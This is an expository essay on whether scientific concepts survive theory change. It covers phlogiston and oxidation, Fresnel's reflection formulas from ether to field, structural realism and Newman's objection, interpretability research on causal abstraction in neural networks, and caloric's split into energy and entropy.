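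| Heating a calx in inflammable air | Calx absorbs phlogiston | Hydrogen takes oxygen from the calx and forms water | Water is incidental in one account and a main product in the other |
| Breathing | The body discharges phlogiston into the air | The body takes in oxygen and gives out carbon dioxide | "Phlogisticated air" has gained an ingredient in one account and lost one in the other |

Words for things on the laboratory bench, such as "calx", "acid" and "inflammable air", are easy to translate because both sides could point to the same powder or gas. "Phlogiston" is harder to translate. "Hydrogen" is the best translation in the acid reaction, but it does not work for burning charcoal, which does not give off hydrogen.

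### What would make the word refer

The descriptive theory of reference sets too strict a standard for whether a word refers to anything. On this theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description that its users associate with it, so "phlogiston" referred to nothing because nothing fits its description. But John Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible, and few people would conclude that he was not talking about atoms, even though nothing in modern physics fits his description of them.

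The causal theory of reference avoids this problem. On this theory, a word refers to whatever caused the phenomena that people introduced it to explain, even if they were badly wrong about what that was. In *In Defense of Convergent Realism*, Hardin and Rosenberg (1982) used a version of this theory to defend realism against Laudan's list. They proposed that an old term refers if we now accept something that plays many of the same causal roles, and concluded that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along.

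Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, replied that Hardin and Rosenberg's standard makes it too easy for a term to refer. Aristotle thought that heavy bodies fall because they seek their natural place, Descartes thought that whirlpools of invisible matter push them down, and Newton explained their fall by gravity. By that standard, Aristotle and Descartes were referring to gravitational attraction, although their theories had no room for a force acting at a distance. All three believed that something makes bodies fall, but Laudan pointed out that people can try to solve the same problem without sharing a solution.

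Phlogiston is an even more awkward case. Oxygen plays a part in burning, rusting and breathing, so a simple causal theory implies that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen. "Dephlogisticated air" would then mean air without oxygen, but the gas it named was nearly pure oxygen.

So a theory of reference needs some descriptive element to allow for terms that fail to refer. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (2010) suggests that scientists often fix what a term refers to with a metaphor, and that the term succeeds if they later find something roughly similar to what the metaphor implied. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how much similarity is enough. Most philosophers think nothing real is similar enough to phlogiston. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, still gives "phlogiston" as an example of a term that seems to refer to nothing real.

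Philip Kitcher argued that the same word can refer to something on one occasion and fail to refer on another. When Priestley reported that his chest had felt light after he breathed dephlogisticated air, the term referred to the gas he had breathed, which was oxygen. When he described dephlogisticated air as what remains after phlogiston has left the air, the term referred to nothing, because nothing fits that description. Kitcher's view has the advantage of making many of Priestley's reports true even though his theory was false.

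Christina McLeish objected in 2005 that we have no legitimate grounds for separating the uses that referred from those that failed to. If we choose the reading that makes most sense to us, what Priestley referred to depends on our beliefs instead of his. His physical contact with the gas is not enough either, because the sample in his jar belonged to many kinds at once, including gases, breathable things and oxygen. There may be no fact about what he would have said if he had learned modern chemistry, and such a fact would not settle what he meant in 1775. McLeish later proposed that each use partly referred to oxygen and partly failed to refer. This fits the evidence better than having to choose one or the other, but it gives no yes or no answer to whether the term referred.

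### Kuhn's case against translation

Kuhn's incommensurability thesis is that rival scientific vocabularies lack a common measure. Part of the thesis concerns standards. For example, the two sides in the phlogiston dispute cared about different problems and disagreed about what counts as a good solution. In the 1980s Kuhn concentrated on a stronger claim about language, and phlogiston was one of his main examples.

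Kuhn argued that chemists had learned the words "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" together, and that none of them can be explained without the others. A principle was an ingredient that gave its own character to whatever contained it, as phlogiston made metals metallic. Modern chemistry has no word for this. A translator who follows Kitcher will write "hydrogen" in one sentence and "oxygen" in another, and will have no replacement in a third. Each sentence may be acceptable on its own, but the reasoning that connected them will be lost. For example, Priestley reasoned that metals in acid give off phlogiston as a gas, and that a calx is a metal without its phlogiston, so the calx of lead should absorb the gas. If we replace "phlogiston" with "hydrogen" throughout, both premises are false and nobody would have had a reason to try the experiment. A historian can learn the old language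 and explain it to others, but Kuhn thought that this was different from translating it.

I find nothing in the chemistry to rescue a word-for-word translation, but Kuhn's argument does not show that the theories had nothing in common.

Schurz and Votsis note that both sides agreed about which materials went into a reaction and which came out, and that every reaction has a reverse. The two sides did sometimes disagree about particular results. Priestley maintained that a careful chemist who heated mercury calx without charcoal would always find a little fixed air, while Lavoisier blamed any fixed air on dirty equipment. But both men could state their disagreement in shared terms.

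### A theorem about what has to survive

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proved that, under four conditions, a new theory must contain a counterpart to the successful part of the old one, however different their ontologies. He gives the conditions in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*.

1. The two theories share a vocabulary for describing experiments and results, and the experiments cover at least two kinds of circumstance. For example, a chemist might expose a metal to damp air (A₁) or put it in hydrochloric acid (A₂).
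2. The old theory contains a theoretical description, φ, with a characteristic result in each circumstance. In symbols, Aᵢ → (φ ↔ Rᵢ). If φ is "rich in phlogiston", R₁ is rusting and R₂ is forming a salt. A chemist who has seen a metal rust can then predict that it will form a salt in acid, even if nobody has tried it.
3. The new theory yields the same predictions, and does so through its own theoretical description of the metal.
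4. Neither theory's account of what a substance is implies anything about which circumstances people will put it in.

The new theory must then contain a description, φ*, that applies to exactly the same things as φ in those circumstances. To predict salt formation from rusting, the new theory needs one description of metals that react and another of those that do not. In the circumstances chemists tested, these two descriptions are exact opposites. If they were not opposites in general, the new theory would imply that nobody could ever put certain metals into acid, which the fourth condition rules out.

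Schurz derives two correspondences between phlogiston theory and modern chemistry. Being rich in phlogiston corresponds to being electropositive, meaning that a substance's atoms readily give up electrons. Losing phlogiston corresponds to donating electrons to a bonding partner. The word "phlogiston" by itself has no counterpart, because the theory's successful predictions never depended on what phlogiston was. Stahl and his successors correctly described how the loss of phlogiston was connected with what happens in experiments, though they were wrong about what the loss consisted of.

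The theorem does not apply to every old theory. Aristotle's physics fails the second condition because it gave each kind of motion a separate cause, and Schurz finds no counterpart for it in Newton's physics.

Phlogiston does not fully satisfy the conditions either. Mercury forms a calx in hot air but does not dissolve in hydrochloric acid, so calcining is not a reliable sign that a metal will form a salt. The strict version of the theorem therefore covers only the more reactive metals. A version that ranked metals by how tightly they held their phlogiston would do better. Chemists had begun to think this way, and the Swedish chemist Torbern Bergman included a column for phlogiston in his 1785 table of affinities.

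Schurz's theorem has another limit that matters more for convergence. Like Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, it does not guarantee that anyone would ever use the counterpart. Chemists do use this one all the time, which is better evidence for convergence than the theorem, because the theorem would hold even if they didn't.

James Ladyman reached a similar conclusion in 2011 with a simpler argument. He argued that chemists kept the classification of reactions into two kinds, each the reverse of the other. Phlogiston chemists called them dephlogistication and phlogistication, and modern chemists call them oxidation and reduction. The classification also outlasted Lavoisier's explanation of it. He thought burning required oxygen, but some substances also burn in chlorine, and modern chemists count that as oxidation because electrons move in the same way. A classification that survives two changes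 of explanation and extends to new cases looks like a good summary of the world, although Lavoisier learned it from chemists who believed in phlogiston.

### Whether chemists dropped it too early

Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, goes further and argues that chemists should have kept both theories, because scientists learn more when they cultivate several systems of practice at once. Part of his case is that Lavoisier's theory was also wrong about a great deal. Lavoisier thought that all acids contain oxygen, but hydrochloric acid contains none. He also thought that the heat of a fire came from caloric, a fluid of heat contained in oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without gaseous oxygen. Chang also disputes Alan Musgrave's argument that phlogiston chemists made no successful new predictions after 1783 while Lavoisier's side continued to do so. For example, Lavoisier predicted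 that iron filings would rust in water and give off hydrogen, but Cavendish's theory implied the same.

Phlogiston may have corresponded to something real that Lavoisier's chemistry left out. The forum post *Lost in Innovation* quotes the American chemist Gilbert Lewis, who wrote in 1926 that oxidation and reduction are the loss or gain of an almost weightless substance "which we do not call phlogiston but electrons". In the 1870s, the British chemist William Odling had favoured a different candidate, chemical potential energy. Chang thinks that if phlogiston theory had survived, it would have helped nineteenth-century scientists study both electricity and energy sooner.

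Neither electrons nor energy matches phlogiston in every case. When zinc dissolves in acid, its electrons pass to hydrogen and leave with the gas, much as phlogiston was supposed to. But when zinc calcines, its electrons stay in the calx, attached to the oxygen, and only energy escapes. Energy fits burning better, but the energy of a fire comes from the fuel and the oxygen together, whereas phlogiston was thought to be an ingredient of the fuel alone.

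Kusch objects on historical grounds that there was no single phlogiston theory to preserve. Chang usually treats phlogiston as a weightless fluid, which makes it resemble electrons, but Cavendish and Richard Kirwan, two of its most able defenders, at various times identified it with inflammable air, which they could weigh. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, but they did not agree on the nature of either. The leading expert on the connection, Martinus van Marum, adopted Lavoisier's theory in 1785 because it suited his electrical research better. Kusch's objection is strong against the claim that phlogiston would have led to electrons sooner, but weaker against the claim that something valuable was lost when chemists abandoned it.

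Chang and Kusch also disagree about how quickly chemists changed their minds. Chang lists 24 chemists who resisted Lavoisier or refused to take sides. Kusch points out that three of them had died by 1786, and that another, Claude-Louis Berthollet, was one of Lavoisier's closest allies. In France, 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's theory by 1789, and 24 more did so in the 1790s. Only six held out after 1789.

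These 69 converts did not all reach their views independently, however. Kusch stresses that most chemists had to decide whose experiments to trust. In Germany the central question was whether fresh mercury calx gives off oxygen. Sigismund Hermbstädt settled it in 1793 by repeating the experiment before more than a dozen witnesses, partly with calx that his opponents had sent him. Kusch thinks that such considerations gave chemists good reasons to prefer Lavoisier, even if the experiments alone did not compel them to. But because chemists relied on each other's results, the speed of the change is weak evidence about whether they would have reached the same concepts working separately.

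### Whether the match needs hindsight

The hindsight objection clearly applies to the match between phlogiston and electrons. Physicists identified the electron in 1897, and nobody in 1780 could have said which part of the phlogiston theory anticipated it.

Phlogiston's last defenders would not have helped much in identifying what the term referred to. Boantza and Gal show in *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston* that they gave up most of their specific claims but still held that the substance existed, which modern chemists reject. In 1796 Priestley still insisted that metals lose something when they calcine, but he no longer tried to say what it was. Antoine François de Fourcroy, one of Lavoisier's collaborators, thought that caloric was just phlogiston under a new name, but later scientists abandoned caloric too. Hydrogen, heat, energy and electrons have all been proposed as the real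 phlogiston, which suggests that each generation chose a candidate from the chemistry of its time.

The match between the two classifications is much less open to this objection. Cavendish gave his rule for converting one theory into the other in 1784, before anyone knew which theory chemists would adopt. A historian can also apply Schurz's second condition to the old chemistry without looking at what replaced it, by asking which descriptions chemists used to reason from one kind of experiment to another. Chemists used the loss and gain of phlogiston. They disagreed about whether phlogiston had weight and whether it was the matter of heat, but they could still make many of the same predictions. Schurz knew the modern answer when he chose his descriptions, so the evidence would be stronger if someone who did not know it chose the same ones.

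### The four questions

"Phlogiston" probably referred to nothing in modern chemistry, although "dephlogisticated air" often referred to oxygen, at least when Priestley meant the gas in his jar.

Chemists still group burning, rusting and breathing together and treat smelting as the reverse of calcination, as phlogiston theory did. They have abandoned the theory's account of weight and its view that metals are compounds and calces are simpler.

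A modern chemist can work out from current theory which substances Priestley would have called rich in phlogiston and where his predictions would fail. But she cannot calculate how much phlogiston an iron bar contains, because modern chemistry has no such quantity. The part of the concept she can recover produced most of the old predictions, and she would need it for her own work even if she had never heard of phlogiston.

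## Checking whether structure survived: light from ether to field

Phlogiston theory was mostly qualitative, so what survived of it was a way of classifying reactions. Nineteenth-century optics allows a more exact comparison. In the early 1820s the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived two formulas for how much light a surface reflects, treating light as a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists have since given up the ether but still use the formulas. Some philosophers conclude that science can correctly describe how things are related even when it is wrong about what they are.

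### Fresnel's derivation

Fresnel thought that an elastic solid, the ether, fills all space, even inside glass and water. He thought light was a sideways vibration of the ether, like the wave along a shaken rope. He assumed that the ether is equally stiff everywhere but denser inside glass, which would make light travel more slowly there. The refractive index, n, is the factor by which light slows down, about 1.5 for ordinary glass. A ray that meets the glass at an angle i from the perpendicular continues inside at a smaller angle t, where sin i = n sin t.

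Suppose first that the ether vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, so that all the motion is along the surface. Let the incoming wave have amplitude 1, the reflected wave amplitude a and the transmitted wave amplitude b. Fresnel made two assumptions.

1. The ether does not slip at the surface, so its motion along the surface is the same on both sides: 1 + a = b.
2. No energy disappears: (1 − a²) cot i = b² cot t. The cotangents combine the density of the ether, the speed of the wave and the width of the beam on each side.

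Solving these for a gives the first formula. The same assumptions give the second formula, for vibrations in the plane of the rays, up to a sign convention.

a⊥ = −sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

a∥ = tan(i − t) / tan(i + t)

For light that strikes glass at 30 degrees, sin t = 0.5/1.5, so t is 19.47 degrees. Then a⊥ = −0.183/0.760 = −0.240 and a∥ = 0.186/1.170 = 0.159. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the glass reflects 5.8% of the first kind of light and 2.5% of the second. Lamplight is an equal mixture of the two, so the glass reflects 4.2% of it.

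The minus sign means that the first kind of wave flips over when it is reflected. Flips of this kind have a visible effect, even though nobody can watch light vibrate. The thinnest part of a soap film looks black because the light reflected from its front surface has flipped and the light reflected from its back surface has not, so the two cancel.

### The same formulas from fields

In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell calculated that electric and magnetic disturbances should travel at nearly the measured speed of light, and concluded that light consists of them. According to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, Hendrik Lorentz applied Maxwell's theory to the reflection of light, a subject Fresnel had studied, in his 1875 doctoral dissertation.

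The field derivation also starts from two conditions at the surface. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + a = b again. The magnetic field along the surface must match too, which for the first kind of light gives (1 − a) cot i = b cot t. Multiplying these two equations gives Fresnel's energy equation, so both derivations lead to the same formula.

Field theory also removed a weakness in Fresnel's argument. When the ether vibrates within the plane of the rays, part of its motion is perpendicular to the surface. Fresnel's formulas imply that this part is n² times as large outside the glass as inside, where n is the glass's refractive index, or 2.25 times when n is 1.5. A solid could not move like that without tearing or piling up at the surface, but the perpendicular part of the electric field does jump by exactly this factor. Lorentz wrote in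 1877 that the existing view of light vibrations did not fully explain reflection, and that any hypothesis with fewer difficulties was welcome.

| | Fresnel | Physics today | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection formulas | Sine and tangent formulas | The same | Yes |
| Direction of vibration | Sideways to the ray | The same | Yes |
| What the amplitude measures | Motion of the ether | Strength of the electric field | Only the role in the equations |
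| Why light slows down in glass | The ether is denser there | Charges in the glass respond to the field | No |
| Speed of the Earth through the medium | A definite number | No such quantity | No |

Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, shows that Maxwell and his followers went on believing in the ether, although philosophers often suggest that physicists dropped it when they adopted Maxwell's equations. Torretti (2007), in *Getting rid of the Ether*, dates its end to 1905, when Einstein declared it superfluous. The formulas therefore survived both the replacement of a mechanical vibration with an electromagnetic one and the later removal of the medium.

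Even while physicists believed in an ether, the formulas did not determine its properties. In the 1830s James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann obtained the same results by assuming that the ether is equally dense everywhere and vibrates at right angles to the direction Fresnel had chosen. In modern terms, their vibration behaves like the magnetic field and Fresnel's like the electric field.

### Structural realism

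Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that Fresnel's equations lasted because they express true relations between things whose nature we cannot know. John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 as structural realism, the view that science gets the relations between things right and that these relations survive changes of theory. He wanted to explain why science succeeds without denying that scientists have repeatedly been wrong about what the world is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Worrall thought that more than successful predictions carried over from Fresnel to Maxwell, but less than the full theory.

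Votsis adds in *Structural Realism* that nobody needed Fresnel's picture of the ether to use his equations. That is true, although Fresnel did need a picture like it to find them.

Structural realism has two main forms. Epistemic structural realists hold that hidden things have natures of their own, but that we can know only how those things are related. Bertrand Russell defended an extreme version in 1927, in which science reveals only the logical pattern of those relations. Ontic structural realists, led by James Ladyman and Steven French, hold that reality consists of structure and that objects are at most secondary to it. Ladyman argued in 1998 that the epistemic form hardly helps realists explain theory change, because it still assumes the hidden objects that scientists kept getting wrong.

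Ladyman's kind of structure includes what would happen under other conditions as well as what does happen. Newton explained that the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth because the Earth's gravity pulls on the Moon's slightly uneven shape. Physicists kept this explanation and its implications for other moons after general relativity replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

Critics of the ontic form ask how there can be relations without things to stand in them. The answer matters little for convergence, because on either view a second science that studied reflection should arrive at Fresnel's formulas, whatever its scientists thought was vibrating.

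### Psillos's objections

Stathis Psillos thinks Worrall gave up too much. Like Hardin and Rosenberg, he argues that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field, but he also requires the field to share the properties physicists relied on in their explanations, such as carrying light and storing its energy. The philosopher Howard Stein pointed out in 1989 that the ether has more in common with the field than modern atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity, although physicists kept only the word "atom".

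Worrall replied that reference is irrelevant, because a nineteenth-century physicist who referred to the field but believed it was an elastic solid was still badly wrong about what the world contains. Both men seem to be right, since a term can refer to something that its users misdescribe.

Psillos's second objection is that structure and nature cannot be cleanly separated. Scientists say what a thing is by describing how it behaves and what laws it obeys, and structural realists call those same descriptions structure. For example, Fresnel discovered that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. This sounds like a fact about light's nature, because it specifies what kind of wave light is, but it is also a relation between two directions, and it survived. If structural realists count whatever survives as structure, they have the same problem of hindsight as selective realists.

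Scientists might also keep equations merely for convenience. Stemeroff (2022) quotes Psillos's suggestion that the retention of structure could be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Convenience is a poor explanation in this case, because experiments had confirmed the formulas and any theory that contradicted them would have been wrong. But this also makes the formulas' survival weaker evidence for convergence, since Lorentz knew which ones he had to recover, and they survived partly because the measurements did. The amplitude is better evidence. It is a latent variable with a sign as well as a size, and Lorentz's theory needed a quantity that behaved in the same way even though the ether's motion could no longer supply it.

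### Equations that survive only as limits

Worrall admitted that the Fresnel case is unusual. Most old equations survive only as approximations, as Newton's formula for momentum did. Niels Bohr made this a rule for building quantum theory, the correspondence principle. For example, quantum models should agree with classical ones when the number of particles is large.

Another of Fresnel's own formulas survived only in this way. In 1818 he predicted how fast light travels through moving water. He thought that water contains more ether than empty space does and carries along only the surplus. If the water moves at speed v in the same direction as the light, the light should travel at

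c/n + v(1 − 1/n²),

where c is its speed in empty space. For water n is about 4/3, so the light should gain 7/16 of the water's speed. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed this in 1851 with water flowing at about seven metres a second, which adds about three metres a second to the light.

In relativity there is no surplus ether. The speed follows from the general rule for combining velocities, which applies equally to a passenger walking along a train:

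(c/n + v) / (1 + v/nc).

At the speed of Fizeau's water, Fresnel's drag formula and the relativistic formula differ by about two parts in a hundred million of the speed the water adds to the light. The difference would be larger if the water could move much faster.

| Speed of the water | Light's speed according to Fresnel | Light's speed according to relativity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.794c | 0.791c |
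| 0.5c | 0.969c | 0.909c |
| 0.9c | 1.144c | 0.985c |

In the last row, Fresnel's formula makes light in water travel faster than light in empty space, which relativity rules out.

The physicist and philosopher Heinz Post proposed a stronger correspondence principle in 1971. As *To What Physics Corresponds* describes it, later theories take over "patterns" and "internal connections" from earlier ones as well as their confirmed laws. Fresnel's formula for light in moving water fits this poorly, because he connected the light's speed with the density of the ether, and physicists kept the numbers but dropped that connection. Recovering an old formula as a limit of a new theory shows that the formula was accurate over some range, but it is much weaker evidence that the two theories share an abstraction.

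The reflection formulas also hold only in particular circumstances, as Wright stresses in tracing them into modern nonlinear optics. A strong enough laser beam can change the refractive index of the glass it enters, so the share of light reflected then depends on the beam's brightness, which Fresnel's formulas don't include. Unlike in the moving-water case, though, ordinary light meets the required conditions almost perfectly.

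### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic objection to Russell. He argued that if we know only the structure of the relations among some hidden things, we know almost nothing about them.

A simple theory can illustrate Newman's argument. On this theory, the world contains three hidden objects and a relation R. The first object has R to the second, the second has R to the third, and R holds in no other case. The theory does not specify what the objects or R are.

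1. In mathematics, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs. Among three people, "taller than" is the set of pairs in which the first person is taller than the second.
2. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, counting pairs of an object with itself. Each pair can be in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible relations.
3. Now take a spoon, a lamp and a shoe. The set containing (spoon, lamp) and (lamp, shoe) is one of the 512, and it has exactly the structure that the theory requires. Five other relations on these objects have it too.
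4. Nothing in step 3 depended on the choice of objects, so any three objects have this structure.

The theory can therefore be false only if the world contains too few objects. The same reasoning works for larger and more complicated structures.

The objection matters for modern structural realism because many versions rely on a method that Frank Ramsey devised in 1929. A Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with "something". Fresnel's theory becomes the claim that there is something with a varying quantity that is related in a specified way to the brightness of reflected light. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman showed in 1985 that if a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true as long as there are enough objects. They concluded that, apart from what we can observe, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery",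 meaning questions about how many things there are.

The structural realists Worrall and Elie Zahar replied by accepting that the Ramsey sentence expresses only a theory's empirical content, but maintained that this content is rich enough for a kind of realism. Others proposed keeping terms that apply to both observable and hidden things. For example, "extended" applies to tables as well as to hidden particles, so a theorist need not replace it with "something". Demopoulos replied that this adds less than it seems to, because the terms that are kept still don't specify the purely hidden relations.

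A third group, including Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, allowed only relations that are natural or causally important, which would exclude an arbitrary list of spoons and lamps. Demopoulos objected that scientists can make significant claims about unnatural relations too. Ladyman and Don Ross rejected the first step of Newman's argument because they think a relation is more than a list of the pairs that happen to stand in it.

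The third reply is the closest to how scientists work, but it makes the natural abstraction hypothesis harder to test. If a researcher decides in advance which relations are natural and then finds that two theories share them, the finding partly follows from that decision. The restriction needs independent support, such as how well the chosen relations predict the results of new experiments.

### The same problem in neural networks

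Researchers often test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm by running the network on two inputs, copying part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network used that algorithm. Networks usually spread each intermediate result over many neurons, so the researchers first map the internal state to new coordinates and do the copying there.

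Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm that solves the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
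- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

A sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. If the internal state preserves everything about the input, the map can in principle recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer and select a state that makes the network output that answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm recorded the order in which the names appeared and used it to choose the recipient. With complicated maps, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. Maps limited to rotating the coordinates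 came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their match improved roughly as the model learned the task. The match found with complicated maps broke down when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this theorem with an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Searle's example was the wall behind him. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations, and they discuss four ways to narrow that class.

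Many researchers permit only linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. But some networks store information in other ways. For example, small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols encode a symbol's position in the size of a signal and its identity in the signal's direction. One could instead require the translation to use natural parts of the system, but this raises the same difficulty as the third reply to Newman. One could also start from an independent account of what the internal states represent.

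Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can judge whether both pairs are alike in this respect. If she does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, she should be able to do the same with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A translation that describes how she does it should predict this success, but there is no reason to expect this of one contrived to fit the shapes and faces. They think a contrived translation still gives a researcher perfect control over the behaviour it covers but explains little, and they do not conclude that it is false.

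Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, studied a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Using a slightly stretched rotation as the map, they found what looked like a record of whether to carry the one. Changing it turned the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81, the answer without the carry. But when they deleted that part of the internal state, the model still scored 98.8%, so it probably had not been using that part. The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes sums with a carry from sums without one and another that shifts the answer by ten. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further restrictions, such as assigning each part of the system to only one part of the abstraction, but reports that these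 only reduce the problem.

### Stating which mappings are allowed

Newman's objection and the theorem about networks both imply that the claim "these two theories share a structure" is incomplete until someone states which translations between the theories are allowed. Physicists already work this way. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the example of length. A rod's length stays the same under the transformations that Newtonian physics allows between moving observers. Under the transformations of relativity, the length changes, and only a combination of distance and time stays the same. Whether length is part of the world's structure therefore depends on which transformations are correct.

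By this standard the Fresnel case is strong. The translation simply replaces the motion of the ether with the electric field and leaves the amplitudes unchanged. It works at every angle, for both kinds of vibration and for any pair of ordinary transparent materials. It also works for light inside glass that strikes the surface too obliquely to escape. Fresnel's formulas give complex numbers in this case. He interpreted them as a shift in the timing of the wave, and the field theory gives the same shift. A translation contrived to fit one set of measurements would be unlikely to work in so many cases.

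### The four questions for the ether

Physicists dropped the word, although slowly, and only after Einstein had shown that they could do without the thing.

Whether "ether" referred to the field depends on how wrong people can be about something and still refer to it. The field fits "ether" far better than any proposed referent fits "phlogiston", since it is present wherever the ether was supposed to be and carries the same energy. But Fresnel's ether was a solid with a density and a state of rest, which the field lacks.

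The relations between measured quantities in the reflection formulas survived exactly, as long as the light is not too intense. Those in the formula for light in moving water survived as an approximation that fails at high speeds.

A modern physicist would need the amplitude of Fresnel's vibration for her own work and can compute it from the electric field, up to a choice of units, but she cannot compute the ether's density in glass or the Earth's speed through the ether.

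## Checking whether a quantity had to carry over: heat and temperature

Lorentz knew which optical formulas he had to recover, because experiments had already confirmed them. A concept would be better evidence for convergence if every adequate theory had to contain it, whatever the theorists were aiming for. Temperature may be such a concept. Between about 1800 and 1865, physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid and split the old "quantity of heat" into two new quantities. They kept temperature, although they changed its definition more than once. A recent theorem about latent variables may explain why they kept it.

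### Heat as a fluid

Lavoisier held that heat is caloric, a weightless elastic fluid that could not be created or destroyed. Its particles were supposed to repel one another and cling to ordinary matter. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, list five successes of the theory. For example, it explained why bodies expand when heated, since the added caloric pushes outwards. It also explained the chemist Joseph Black's discovery that melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer. On the caloric theory, the fluid combines with the water in a "latent" form that a thermometer cannot detect, and comes out again when the water freezes.

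Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton had assumed that when a sound wave compresses air by 1%, the pressure rises by 1%, as it does in slow compression. This gives about 280 metres a second at the freezing point of water, but sound travels at about 331. Laplace saw that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for heat to escape. According to the theory, the compression turns latent caloric into its detectable form, which warms the air and raises its pressure further. *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle* (Callendar, 1910), a sympathetic history by a British physicist, gives the required pressure rise as 1.41% for each 1% of compression. This multiplies Newton's speed by √1.41 and gives 332 metres a second. Laplace also proved that 1.41 must be the ratio of air's heat capacity when it is free to expand to its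 heat capacity at a fixed volume. French experimenters who compressed and expanded air directly found 1.354 in 1819 and 1.375 in 1822.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get from heat. He compared a steam engine to a water wheel. In his account, caloric does work as it falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and none of it disappears. Carnot concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol. If some engine did better than a reversible one, meaning an ideal engine that can also run backwards, part of its output could drive the reversible engine in reverse and return all the heat to the boiler. The rest of its output would be work produced with no net use of heat, which Carnot held to be impossible.

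Carnot tested this with the poor data he had. He calculated that at 78.7°C, where alcohol boils, a kilocalorie of heat would yield 1.230 kilogram-metres of work per degree of temperature drop in an engine using alcohol, and 1.212 in one using steam.

### One fluid, two quantities

Friction was always difficult for the caloric theory to explain. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, boiled about 12 kilograms of cold water in two and a half hours by turning a blunt borer against metal. The boring produced only about 270 grams of metal powder, which had the same heat capacity as the solid metal, so it was hard to believe that so much caloric had come out of it. Humphry Davy then melted two blocks of ice by rubbing them together. Ice must gain heat to become water, so this heat could not have been squeezed out of the ice.

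Mendoza's *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (1961) summarises the standard history, in which another half-century passed before James Joule accurately measured how much work produces a given amount of heat. Those years were less orderly than that history suggests. Brush's *The Wave Theory of Heat* describes how many physicists between 1830 and 1850 took heat to be a vibration of an ethereal fluid, a theory that later generations forgot.

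In the theory that replaced caloric, an engine uses up some of its heat. Suppose an ideal engine takes 1,000 joules from a boiler at 500 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and has a condenser at 300 kelvins. It turns 400 joules into work and passes the other 600 to the condenser. But the heat divided by the temperature is the same at both ends, since 1,000/500 and 600/300 are both 2. Rudolf Clausius named this quantity entropy in 1865.

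Callendar thought that entropy was "merely caloric under another name", and proposed the "carnot" as its unit. Boiling away a gram of water takes about six carnots. If caloric is entropy, Carnot's comparison of a heat engine to a water wheel holds exactly for an ideal engine, since the same amount of entropy leaves the boiler as reaches the condenser.

The identification of caloric with entropy fails for the experiments in which chemists actually measured caloric. If someone mixes a kilogram of water at 80°C with a kilogram at 20°C, both end up at 50°C, and the cold water gains exactly as much energy as the hot water loses. The entropy changes do not balance, because the hot water loses 372 joules per kelvin and the cold water gains 408.

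| Belief about caloric | True of energy? | True of entropy? |
|---|---|---|
| Cold water gains what hot water loses | Yes | No, the cold water gains more |
| An ideal engine passes on all it receives | No, some becomes work | Yes |
| Friction cannot create it | True of total energy, but friction turns work into heat | No |

In *The Measurement of Heat and the Scope of Carnot's Principle*, Lunn recognises two kinds of conservation, one named after Black and the other after Carnot. Wang, in *Clausius' thermodynamics, the logical conclusion of the conceptual differentiation of caloric*, says that the concept of caloric was divided into energy, entropy and heat, and that heat came to mean a disorganised form of energy.

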